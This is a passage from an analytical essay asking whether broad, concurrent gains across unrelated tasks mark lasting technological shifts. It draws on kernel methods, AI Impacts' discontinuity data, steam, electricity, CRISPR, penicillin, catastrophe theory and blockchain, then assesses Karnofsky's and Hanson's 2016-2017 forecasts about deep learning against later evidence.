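The same method later succeeded at the same kinds of task, so the episode was not a false alarm. LeCun's 1989 network had 9,760 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 digits. AlexNet was about 6,000 times as large and learned from about 165 times as many examples. Each took several days to train on the hardware of its time. An observer in 1990 would have been right to conclude from the breadth of these results that the method was general, but could not have told from them that it would take more than twenty years to dominate AI.

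### Kernel methods, about 1995 to 2005

The methods that displaced neural networks also succeeded on many unrelated tasks. The best known is the support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik described in its standard form in 1995. It separates two classes of examples, such as spam and genuine email, by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. When no straight boundary works, it uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two examples. The right kernel has the same effect as placing the examples in a space with many more dimensions, where a straight boundary may exist, without computing their positions there. Unlike a neural network, a support vector machine has a single best solution, which training reliably finds.

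In 1998 Thorsten Joachims tested support vector machines on sorting news stories by topic. They scored 86.4 on a measure that balances missed stories against wrongly included ones, compared with 82.3 for the best of four older methods. In 2000 Michael Brown and colleagues found them better than several alternatives at identifying the function of yeast genes from laboratory measurements. Others used them to find faces in photographs and predict the structure of proteins. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf used them to reach an error rate of 0.56% on a standard set of handwritten digits, slightly better than the 0.7% that the best convolutional network achieved in LeCun's 1998 comparison.

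Kernel methods arguably meet the five conditions better than any other wave before 2012. One method brought measured gains on unrelated tasks within a few years, often on established benchmarks and against methods that other researchers had tuned. The gains were mostly modest, and in digit recognition they were barely above the trend. In 2006, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil tested ten kinds of method on eleven problems and found that combinations of decision trees did better on average. Support vector machines still became a default tool in machine learning, but few people call them a revolution.

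The likely reason is that support vector machines still relied on people for the hardest part of difficult tasks, which was designing how each example would be described. Word counts were enough for news stories, but specialists spent years developing descriptions for photographs. The winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests fed hand-designed descriptions into support vector machines. Although the method was easy to transfer to new tasks, the descriptions were not, and benchmark scores did not show how much of each success was due to the descriptions.

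Kernel methods also scaled poorly to large datasets. In its basic form, a support vector machine compares every training example with every other. For the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, that would be 1.44 trillion comparisons, and ten times as many pictures would need a hundred times as many comparisons. Shortcuts exist, but most give up some of the kernel's flexibility.

Support vector machines and convolutional networks had looked equal on digits, but a 2004 test on objects showed a difference. LeCun, Fu Jie Huang and Léon Bottou photographed fifty toys, such as animals and cars, from many angles and in different lighting, then tested each method on toys it had not seen before. On low-resolution images, support vector machines got about 13% wrong and convolutional networks about 7%. When the researchers added cluttered backgrounds and many more training images, the support vector machines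 became impractical to run, while the networks still worked.

### Would transfer cost and scale have separated them?

| | General problem solvers | Expert systems | Neural networks after 1986 | Kernel methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated tasks? | Mostly puzzles | Partly, much diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| Within the same few years? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
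| Above the earlier trend? | No scores | Rarely measured | Yes for proteins, otherwise unclear | Yes for text, barely for digits |
| Fair baseline? | No | Rarely | Mixed | Mostly |
| Cheap to apply to the next task? | No | No | Yes, where data existed | Yes, where good descriptions existed |
| Better with more data and computing? | Hardly | No | Yes in backgammon, otherwise hard to test | Only up to a point |

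The two waves that ended in winters had many applications but few measured gains. Observers were misled because they counted applications, a mistake that the conditions on trend and baseline would have prevented. Those conditions are much less useful for telling the two later waves apart, because both produced real gains. A forecaster in 2002 would have had good reason to prefer kernel methods to neural networks, even though neural networks were about to become far more important.

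The work needed to apply expert systems to new tasks would have exposed their weakness, but only to someone who looked at finished products. The three days spent on a medical prototype suggested that the knowledge problem was nearly solved, while the 50 person-years spent on R1 suggested that it was far from solved. The useful measure is how much work it takes to bring the latest system into regular use compared with the one before. If that doesn't fall, each new task will take as much work as the last.

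Improvement with scale better distinguishes neural networks from the other approaches. Faster computers let a general problem solver search only a few more steps ahead. Expert systems could not learn from data, which Software Memories lists among the technical reasons for the industry's failure. Kernel methods improved with more examples until the computation became unmanageable. Neural networks kept improving, but hardly anyone could have shown this in 1990, because the necessary computers and datasets did not exist. The toy experiment came fourteen years later and used only small images.

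Both criteria also benefit from hindsight, since it is easy to pick measures that sort four cases whose outcomes are known. The four cases are also a biased sample. Historians remember these waves because they spread widely, and have mostly forgotten techniques that never worked on more than one or two tasks. A test of breadth would have correctly rejected those techniques, so looking only at the famous waves makes breadth seem less reliable than it is.

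## Does breadth mark real shifts in other technologies?

All four earlier waves of AI spread to many tasks, so they offer no evidence of how often a narrow advance matters. Other technologies include both broad advances, which brought gains on many unrelated tasks, and narrow ones, which brought gains on only one. Some of each kind lasted, meaning that people kept using them and building on them, and some came to nothing. If breadth is a good sign of a real shift, most broad advances should have lasted, and few narrow ones should have mattered much.

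### Large jumps on a single measure

AI Impacts collected sudden jumps in the history of technology to learn how likely such a jump was in AI. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), researchers gathered suggested examples, found a measure that each invention might have affected, and calculated how many years early the invention had come, as they did for AlexNet. They called a jump large if the invention came at least 100 years early, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke from a well-defined trend.

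A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. AlexNet's jump was three to six years, too small to be among the 88.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures (three versions) | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
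| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships (two versions) | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, for passengers and for weapons | 351 for weapons |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | 7,000 |
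| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Seven of the ten events were jumps in one measure. The other three were jumps in two or three measures that are almost the same thing, such as a ship's tonnage and its weight. The researchers usually looked at only one or two measures for each invention, so this doesn't prove that the inventions improved nothing else. But when they did check another measure, they usually found no jump.

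Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example of a technology that mattered because of one property. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion than conventional ones, but their strength changed warfare and diplomacy. An observer who waited for gains on several unrelated tasks would have missed this shift. The case looks broader if the real advance was nuclear fission, which also led to power stations and medical isotopes, but the power stations came a decade after the bomb.

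The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a narrow advance that sped up only short messages. Before 1858, a message from New York to London took over a week by ship. The cable carried its first 98 words in 16 hours, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. AI Impacts found no jump in how much information people could send over a given distance. The cable also broke after about a month, and nobody had another working one until 1866. But merchants needed short messages, and the economist Claudia Steinwender later showed that cotton prices in New York and Liverpool moved closer together once a cable was working.

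Some of the largest jumps led to little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time and nobody had wanted one. If so, the jump reflected new demand rather than new technical ability.

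A jump is still some evidence that progress on the same measure will speed up. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### How common are such jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts warns that this share is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because it chose trends that people already suspected of containing such a jump.

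The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by starting from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had no particular interest in jumps. After reading a little about each, he judged that 19 had made a sudden jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to 10%. The guess looks reasonable, since AI Impacts had studied eight of his technologies and found a large robust jump in three.

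Sempere's figure is a better base rate than 32%, though it rests on one person's quick reading, and a list of technologies that people remember leaves out most of those that failed. If the figure is roughly right, nine in ten technologies never make a leap this large, so a forecaster who recognised technological shifts only by huge jumps would miss many of them. Neither study recorded how many unrelated tasks each technology improved, so they don't show whether breadth would have been a better guide.

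### Steam and electricity

Economists' standard examples of general purpose technologies have broad uses, but their gains were spread over many decades. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines and for decades did little else. James Watt patented a much more fuel-efficient design in 1769, and steam later drove mills, locomotives and ships. Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam contributed little to British economic growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's patent. Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983).

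Steam was plainly a real shift, though it fails the timing condition for concurrent gains by several decades. An observer in 1800 would have seen a good mine pump that had begun to turn the machinery in some mills. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg found that American counties that adopted the Corliss steam engine, an efficient design patented in 1849, gained population faster.

Electricity was slow to start but then spread faster. Factories first used electric motors in the mid-1880s, but electric power had no large effect on American manufacturing until the early 1920s, four decades after the first power stations opened. The economist Paul David pointed this out in 1990, when he compared the history of electricity with that of the computer, which at the time seemed to have done little for productivity.

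David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay largely to existing factories. Steam-powered factories drove their machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts. At first, owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting, which saved little. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But these savings didn't justify abandoning a serviceable old building. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from factories' own generators.

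When the gains came, they were large and very broad. For about thirty years, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate was over 5%. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had done unusually well in the decade before. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished growth that rises everywhere at once, like yeast, from growth that pops up in odd places, like mushrooms, and David and Wright use his comparison to describe the 1920s as yeast-like.

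David and Wright attribute this acceleration equally to electricity and to a sharp rise in the cost of labour. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. Hourly wages in industry rose 50 to 70% relative to other prices within a decade, so employers became choosier about whom they hired and workers changed jobs less often. More expensive labour also affected every industry, and the effects of such a shared cause can be mistaken for those of a general technology. An observer in 1929 might therefore have given electricity too much credit. David had estimated in 1990 that the growth in electric motors statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration.

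International comparisons also cast doubt on the link between electrification and broad productivity gains. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. The gains varied widely between countries and between industries. Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007), in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*, found a clear effect in Sweden, but it was on energy productivity (output per unit of energy) and in the broad branches of industry that used electricity for several purposes. Few people doubt that electricity was a real shift, but it is much less certain that the breadth of the American gains in the 1920s measures its contribution.

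### Can patents reveal breadth?

Economists have tried to measure breadth directly with patents, which have to cite the earlier inventions they build on. If patents in many different fields cite an invention, it was presumably useful in all those fields. The usual score, called generality, is

G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is the share of an invention's citations that come from field j. Suppose ten later patents cite an invention, five from one field and one each from five others. Its generality is 1 − (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) = 0.70. If all ten came from the same field, it would be 0.

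Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, applied this and related measures to the 780 most heavily cited American patents granted between 1967 and 1999. Most of the patents that stood out were in information technology, especially software and internet transactions. That is encouraging, though the importance of computers was already obvious by 2004 without patent data.

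The score is least reliable for recent patents, which are the ones a forecaster would most want to judge. A patent with only two or three citations can't show a wide spread, so recent patents look narrower than they are. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying the score by N ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of citations, but the result is still noisy when N is small. Patent classes also differ in size. The American patent office put all of inorganic chemistry in one class and divided optics among several, so an optical invention can look general even if only other optics patents cite it.

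In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used citations to patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s to test whether electricity was a general purpose technology, and concluded that it was not. In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017), Petralia argues that the test was at fault. Computerised patent records began in 1975, so citation measures count only citations made about half a century after the inventions of the 1920s. By then an engineer designing an electric drill had no reason to cite an early motor. Petralia used information from the time instead, and by those measures electricity met all the usual criteria. Electrical inventions rose from about 1% of American patents in 1850 to nearly 10% in 1930. Incomes and wages also rose in the counties where electrical invention spread.

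The same kind of test may have given a false positive for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few millionths of a millimetre. Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, found its patents significantly more general than those in information technology. Nanotechnology has since contributed to coatings, computer chips and vaccines, but hardly anyone would now rank it above information technology. One likely reason its patents looked so general is that the word "nanotechnology" refers to a range of sizes, so inventions with no technique in common can share the label, as Deep Blue and AlphaGo shared the label "AI".

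### Gene editing

Outside AI, CRISPR best fits the pattern of concurrent gains. In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues reported that a bacterial protein called Cas9 cuts DNA at a chosen place when given a short piece of RNA that matches the sequence there. By the end of January 2013 other groups had used it to edit human cells, zebrafish and bacteria. Researchers edited yeast, mice, fruit flies, worms, rats, rice and wheat later that year, and monkeys early in 2014.

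These tasks can reasonably be treated as unrelated, even though every organism on the list stores its genes in DNA, because success with one organism didn't use to predict success with another. Biologists had been disabling chosen genes in mice since the late 1980s but couldn't do so in rats until around 2009.

CRISPR also had to improve on two strong earlier tools, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, which could already cut DNA at chosen places. Zinc fingers were broad as well, and between 2002 and 2009 they had worked in flies, human cells, zebrafish, rats and maize. But with either tool, a laboratory had to engineer a new protein for every place it wanted to cut. CRISPR needed only a new guide of about twenty letters of RNA, which a supplier could make cheaply in a few days. It was also more effective. In 2013 Qiurong Ding and colleagues compared CRISPR with TALENs in human stem cells and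 found the intended kind of mutation in 51 to 79% of cell colonies with CRISPR and 0 to 34% with TALENs.

An observer could have known most of this by early 2014, and the shift has lasted. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, after a trial in which 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe attack of pain.

### A broad advance that one trend does not show

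Penicillin was useful against many unrelated infections. American companies began to mass-produce it between 1942 and 1944, and doctors soon used it for infected wounds, pneumonia, gonorrhoea and syphilis. Bacterial infection of the heart valves had killed nearly everyone who developed it, but by the mid-1940s penicillin cured more than half of patients.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no jump in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest departure from the trend was worth only five years and came around 1940, before American doctors had penicillin. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain part of that early fall. Reported cases fell smoothly, by about 80% over fifteen years.

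One reason is that deaths respond slowly to a cure. Peterman and Kidd report in *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015* that before penicillin, syphilis killed about 10% of those infected within 40 years. Many people who died of syphilis in 1950 had therefore caught it long before the drug existed, and some already had damage that no antibiotic could repair.

The earlier treatment, arsenic and bismuth, cured over 90% of patients who completed the course, compared with about 85% for penicillin, though doctors may have defined a cure differently. But the old course took about a year of injections with toxic side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients received enough. If these figures are roughly comparable, the old treatment cured about 23% of the patients who began it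 (0.25 × 90%), and penicillin about 85%. Comparing cure rates only among patients who finished would therefore miss a nearly fourfold improvement among all those who started.

A flat trend on one task is therefore weak evidence against a new technology unless the measure would have moved quickly if the technology worked.

### Catastrophe theory

In the 1970s a branch of mathematics seemed to apply to almost everything. The French mathematician René Thom had studied systems that settle at the lowest point of a smooth landscape, whose shape depends on a few outside factors. He showed that with up to four such factors, sudden changes typically take one of only seven basic forms. The simplest form with two factors is the cusp, where the resting state x satisfies

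x³ − bx − a = 0

If b is negative, x changes gradually as a changes. If b is positive, the system can rest in either of two states over a range of values of a. With b = 3, for example, a system in the lower state stays there until a rises to 2, when x jumps from −1 to 2. The system returns to the lower state only when a falls to −2.

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman and his followers found cusps in many things that change suddenly, including stock market crashes, heartbeats, prison riots and the growth of embryos. In one well-known example, the two factors were a dog's rage and fear, and a dog that felt a lot of both could switch abruptly from retreating to attacking.

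Raphael Zahler and Héctor Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977 and at greater length the following year. They argued that the modelers assumed what they set out to prove, relied on quantities such as rage that had no agreed scale, and made predictions that were either vague or wrong. Thom's theorem fixes the shape of the surface only after one has stretched and bent the axes as needed, so nearly any record of sudden changes can be made to look like a cusp. Like the theories that Castellani and colleagues distrust, catastrophe theory connected many facts partly because it was flexible.

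Defenders of catastrophe theory replied that the critics had concentrated on the most speculative examples and misunderstood some of them. They also pointed, correctly, to successes in physics. The theory predicts the detailed patterns of bright lines that form when light passes through rippled water, and optics experiments confirmed these predictions. It has also helped engineers study how structures buckle.

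The main difference between catastrophe theory's application to optics and its application to aggression in dogs was that the optical predictions were checked against measurements. Outside the physical sciences, researchers hardly ever reported a prediction that was better than a simpler model's. Zeeman and colleagues fit a cusp to records of disturbances at Gartree prison in England in 1972, but those events had already happened. By the early 1980s most social scientists had lost interest, though a few still fit cusps to data with better statistical methods. The theory had some use, but it didn't transform the study of biology and society as its proponents had claimed it would.

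### Blockchain outside finance

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so that no single participant can secretly change an old entry. It was invented to run the digital currency Bitcoin. Between about 2015 and 2018, companies and governments proposed blockchains for land registers, medical records, voting, foreign aid and tracking goods. Judged by these proposals, the technology was as broad as expert systems had been.

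In 2018 John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud looked for results from blockchain projects in international development. They found 43 projects and many press releases, but no documented evidence that any of the projects had achieved what its promoters described. None of the companies they asked directly would share data on results.

Walmart reported that its staff had needed almost seven days to trace a packet of sliced mangoes back to the farm, and that a trial blockchain system did it in 2.2 seconds. But the old process was a weak baseline for judging blockchain. Most of the improvement probably came from replacing scattered records with digital ones in a common format, which an ordinary shared database could have held just as well.

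TradeLens, a system for shipping documents that IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk launched in 2018, was perhaps the most ambitious blockchain project outside finance. In 2022 they announced that they were closing it because too few others in the industry had fully joined, a problem that better record-keeping would not have solved. Blockchains remain important in digital currencies, and some tracking systems still use them, but they have not transformed everything else as proposed.

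### Hits, false alarms and misses

Breadth could be a loose test, which counts the uses people describe, or a strict one, which applies the five conditions for concurrent gains. A hit is a lasting shift that passes the test, a miss is a lasting shift that fails it, and a false alarm is a technology that passes but doesn't bring the shift people expected.

| Case | Measured outcome? | Lasting shift? | Counting uses | Requiring concurrent gains |
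|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Yes, over a century | Yes | Hit | Miss, gains too far apart |
| Electricity | Yes, in the 1920s | Yes | Hit | Hit, but forty years late |
| CRISPR | Yes, within two years | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| Penicillin | Yes, for several infections | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, on one measure | Yes | Miss | Miss |
| Transatlantic telegraph | Yes, on one measure | Yes | Miss | Miss |
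| *Great Eastern* | Yes, on size | No | Correctly rejected | Correctly rejected |
| Paris Gun | Yes, on altitude | No | Correctly rejected | Correctly rejected |
| Catastrophe theory in biology and society | Hardly | No | False alarm | Correctly rejected |
| Blockchain outside finance | Rarely, with weak baselines | No | False alarm | Correctly rejected |

Counting a technology's uses identifies four of the six real shifts, but it also wrongly flags two fashions. Requiring gains across uses at the same time rules out both fashions but identifies only three of the shifts, because it misses steam. Electricity passes this stricter test only because the period measured starts when its gains begin.

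Several of these entries are debatable. Counting fission instead of the bomb would turn a miss into a hit under the loose test, and a strict reader could mark electricity as a miss because higher wages explain part of its gains.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

The strict test may still raise false alarms, even though it rejected all four failures in the table. If those four were a random sample of all failed technologies, a test that wrongly passed half of all failures would still reject all four about 6% of the time. They are also far from a random sample, because catastrophe theory and blockchain are well known as fashions due to how few measured results supported them, which is also what the strict test checks.

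Selective memory can distort the result even more. Suppose, for illustration, that inventors produce 1,000 new techniques, of which 50 become lasting shifts. Early on, 30 of those 50 look broad, and so do 95 of the other 950. A technique that looks broad therefore has a 30 in 125 chance of lasting, or 24%. But if historians remember all 30 successes and only five of the failures, the success rate will appear to be 30 in 35, or 86%. This bias makes breadth look more reliable than it is, while the famous failures of early AI make it look less reliable.

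The list of general purpose technologies has a similar problem as a test of breadth, because scholars chose the technologies on it for being broad. They also disagree about what belongs there. David and Wright note that scholars have added lasers, railways, the factory system and even chemical engineering, and doubt that history is long enough for so many separate revolutions. Graham and Iacopetta think economists have neglected materials, above all steel, whose output in four leading European countries grew from about 125,000 tons in 1861 to 32 million in 1913.

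A proper sample would have to start from techniques as they looked when they were new. Researchers could list every new technical term that appeared in a given year's patents or papers and draw some at random, including ones nobody has heard of since. They would decide in advance what counts as unrelated tasks, then score each technique's breadth using only what people had published within, say, five years of the term's first appearance. Other people who hadn't seen the scores would judge which techniques had lasted. Closely related techniques would have to count as one case, or ten variants of gene editing would look like ten independent successes.

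The sample would also have to be large and old. If one technique in twenty brings a lasting shift, researchers need about 600 techniques to obtain 30 that did. If 18 of those 30 looked broad early on, researchers would estimate that 60% of real shifts do, give or take about 18 points. A sample from 2015 would be too recent, because anyone who judged electric motors ten years after they first entered a factory would have recorded a failure.

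## What did observers conclude in 2016 and 2017, and were they right?

Karnofsky, Constantin and the economist Robin Hanson drew very different conclusions from much the same early successes in deep learning. Constantin saw no reason to think that existing algorithms were general-purpose. Karnofsky thought there was a serious chance that AI would transform the world within twenty years, while Hanson expected the boom to end in a bust. Half of those twenty years have now passed, so we can check much of what they said.

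### Karnofsky's 10%

Karnofsky's forecast was about transformative AI, AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is hard to score, so he added more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough. For example, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people. It would also qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then brought about such a change. He put the probability by 2036 at 10% or more. He was moderately confident that a thorough investigation would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

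The breadth of deep learning was only part of Karnofsky's argument. Three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had been listing the important kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. The list did not look especially long. Many of its problems might share a solution, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list could have led him to a much lower probability.

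A forecast depends heavily on the length of such a list. Suppose breakthroughs as general as deep learning arrive at random, one every twenty years on average. If transformative AI needs one more, the chance of getting it within twenty years is 63%. If it needs three, the chance is 8%, and if it needs ten, about one in nine million. Karnofsky did not derive his 10% this way, but the example shows why he cared whether one to three breakthroughs might be enough.

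Outsiders could not check the list, because the researchers had not published it. Karnofsky also admitted that the researchers were his friends, were early in their careers, were not a representative sample, and might well have missed many problems. A list like this can be short because nobody has yet run into the problems that belong on it.

Some people told Karnofsky to discount such forecasts heavily because AI had produced false alarms before. He accepted that researchers had been overconfident at least once, before the mid-1970s, and that his organisation might well have believed them. But he found that they had been fairly cautious since then, so he thought the history justified some discount, but not a large one. This is reasonable as an answer about how well researchers predict human-level machines, but it leaves out the expert-systems boom. The forecasts that failed then were about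 sales, but many people believed them because one technique seemed to work almost everywhere, which is the same reason Karnofsky found deep learning promising.

### Hanson's pipes

Hanson had argued the opposite to Karnofsky a few weeks before the forecast appeared. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he thought the brain had many different modules, several of which might take part in a single task. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. He said that software, economies and living things mostly improve through many small changes, and that most innovations help only one industry. Google's software advances gave it a great advantage over its competitors but were small compared with the world economy.

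Karnofsky's side replied that even if a few insights did not directly improve many abilities, they might let a system learn to improve in many areas. The finished system could then be as complicated as Hanson expected, but its complexity would come from training rather than from human designers. This was a good reply because it greatly weakened Hanson's examples. AlexNet, for instance, learned its filters in training, so its builders did not have to invent each one separately.

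Later that year Hanson predicted a bust in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine an innovation that made every kind of pipe cheaper, which might save the world a large part of what it spends on pipes. An innovation that helped only with the very largest pipes would allow more dramatic demonstrations but would probably be worth less, because most of the value of pipes is in the small ones.

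Hanson thought deep learning was like a technique for giant pipes, because it worked best with plentiful data and needed skilled staff, while most companies' prediction problems were small. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that think they want advanced AI really need linear regression, a basic statistical method, on cleaned-up data. Hanson had also heard that most attempts to use the new methods on typical business problems produced less value than the old methods would have.

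Hanson judged breadth by economic effects. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. If deep learning were the start of a change that large, Hanson argued, it should already be creating "huge new revenue streams, across a very wide range of possible application areas", and share prices should have risen much more. He allowed that self-driving cars might be a big exception. But even if they replaced most drivers within a few decades, he said, that would be within the historical range of automation, and ten more occupations of that size would have to be automated to show that this time was different.

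Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because customers can compare a product with what they already have. But revenue lags behind the technology, so electric motors would have failed Hanson's test for decades. Companies also buy products that don't work for them, as many did with expert systems, so revenue is strong evidence only if it lasts.

### How lumpy is progress?

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained his longer forecast, that human-level AI was at least a century away. It depended on his view that progress is seldom "lumpy", meaning that it seldom comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. He pointed out that the most cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but not an unusual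 one for the previous 70 years of computing.

His extreme example shows how two people who expect the same average wait can give very different odds for the next twenty years. If human-level AI depends on a single discovery that will take 200 years on average, there is a 1 in 200 chance of making it in any given year. Over twenty years that adds up to nearly 10%, about the same as Karnofsky's minimum. If it depends on a great many small advances instead, the quick and slow ones average out, and it will take about 200 years, perhaps 10% more or less, so there is almost no chance of it arriving in the next twenty.

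The weak point in Hanson's argument is his estimate of 200 years. Smooth progress can also be fast, and he estimated the distance left by asking AI researchers how far their fields had advanced, then assuming the same pace would continue. Citations are also a doubtful guide, since they measure how researchers assign credit rather than how much machines improve.

### Had automation changed by 2019?

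Hanson then looked for signs of the supposed revolution in data on jobs. Scholl and Hanson's *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), published in *Economics Letters* the following year, used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 American jobs were between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that if deep learning was taking over work that older machines could not do, the features that predict which jobs are automated should have changed.

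Twenty-five ordinary features of jobs accounted for about 55% of the variation in automation. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. The same features predicted automation throughout the period. Pay, employment and other people's measures of which jobs were vulnerable accounted for about 15% of the variation and added little to the 25 features. On average, pay and employment did not change in jobs that became more automated.

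Scholl and Hanson found no change in the average level of automation either, but this result is less certain because the experts' standards may have drifted, as Hanson conceded in his Overcoming Bias post *Automation*. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019, which could hide a large increase. Drift would be less likely to hide changes to which jobs were automated.

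The study is good evidence that deep learning had not changed work much within seven years of AlexNet. It is weak evidence about the following decades, because a similar study of electric motors in the 1890s would probably have found no effect either. In a note added in 2025 to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson reports that, according to Scholl, another five years of data had not changed the result much, which strengthens it.

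### Papers and job advertisements

Other researchers were much more willing to call the technology general. In December 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote that machine learning was clearly a general purpose technology, like the steam engine and electricity. Their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How Machine Learning May Change Jobs* (2017), predicted a larger and faster transformation than earlier computers had brought. But they also wrote that there was no wide agreement on which tasks machine learning did well, so they were more confident about its breadth than the evidence justified.

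The first of that evidence soon came from research papers. Klinger and colleagues found that deep learning papers received about 6.2 citations a year, compared with 2.5 for other papers in their collection. But the deep learning papers were concentrated in a few subjects, such as computer vision and machine learning.

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, searched a large index of journals for terms such as "neural network" and found rapid growth in every broad area of science. In 2018 the papers they found made up 2.6% of those in technology, 1.02% in the physical sciences and 0.3% in the life sciences and biomedicine. These shares were small, but the life-science share had grown by 47% in a year. Early on, about 70% of the life-science papers they found also counted as computer science, and by 2018 only about 20% did. Biologists had apparently begun to use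 the method for their own purposes instead of supplying data to computer scientists.

These shares are, if anything, too high, because the search terms also picked up older networks with few layers. Wide use also did not always take research in new directions. In the health sciences, papers that used deep learning tended to receive more citations, though less predictably, and were less likely to combine ideas from different fields in new ways. Bianchini and colleagues concluded that researchers were using deep learning mainly to cope with the growth of knowledge inside their own fields.

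Employers' plans offer a test closer to Hanson's. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) compared 21 technologies using online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. The list came from a consultancy's yearly charts of fashionable technologies and included blockchain, nanotechnology and CRISPR. For each technology, they measured how evenly the advertisements mentioning it were spread across industries. They also measured how many of those advertisements were for research jobs, what share of the total that was, and how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries. Research jobs matter because a general purpose technology should keep improving and prompt inventions in the industries that adopt it.

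Machine learning and several related technologies came at or near the top on all the measures, and most of the others looked unlikely to become general purpose technologies. The method also helped to predict later changes in patent-based measures. However, it only ranks technologies against one another, and job advertisements show only what companies hope to do. The leading group also included data science, data mining and business intelligence, which make heavy use of simpler statistics. A company that hired a data scientist to run linear regressions would have counted in the group's favour, even though it was doing what Hanson recommended.

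By the end of the decade, deep learning had spread very widely but thinly. This fits a general purpose technology at an early stage, but it also fits Hanson's technique for giant pipes, which a few people in every industry might need.

### The record to late 2026

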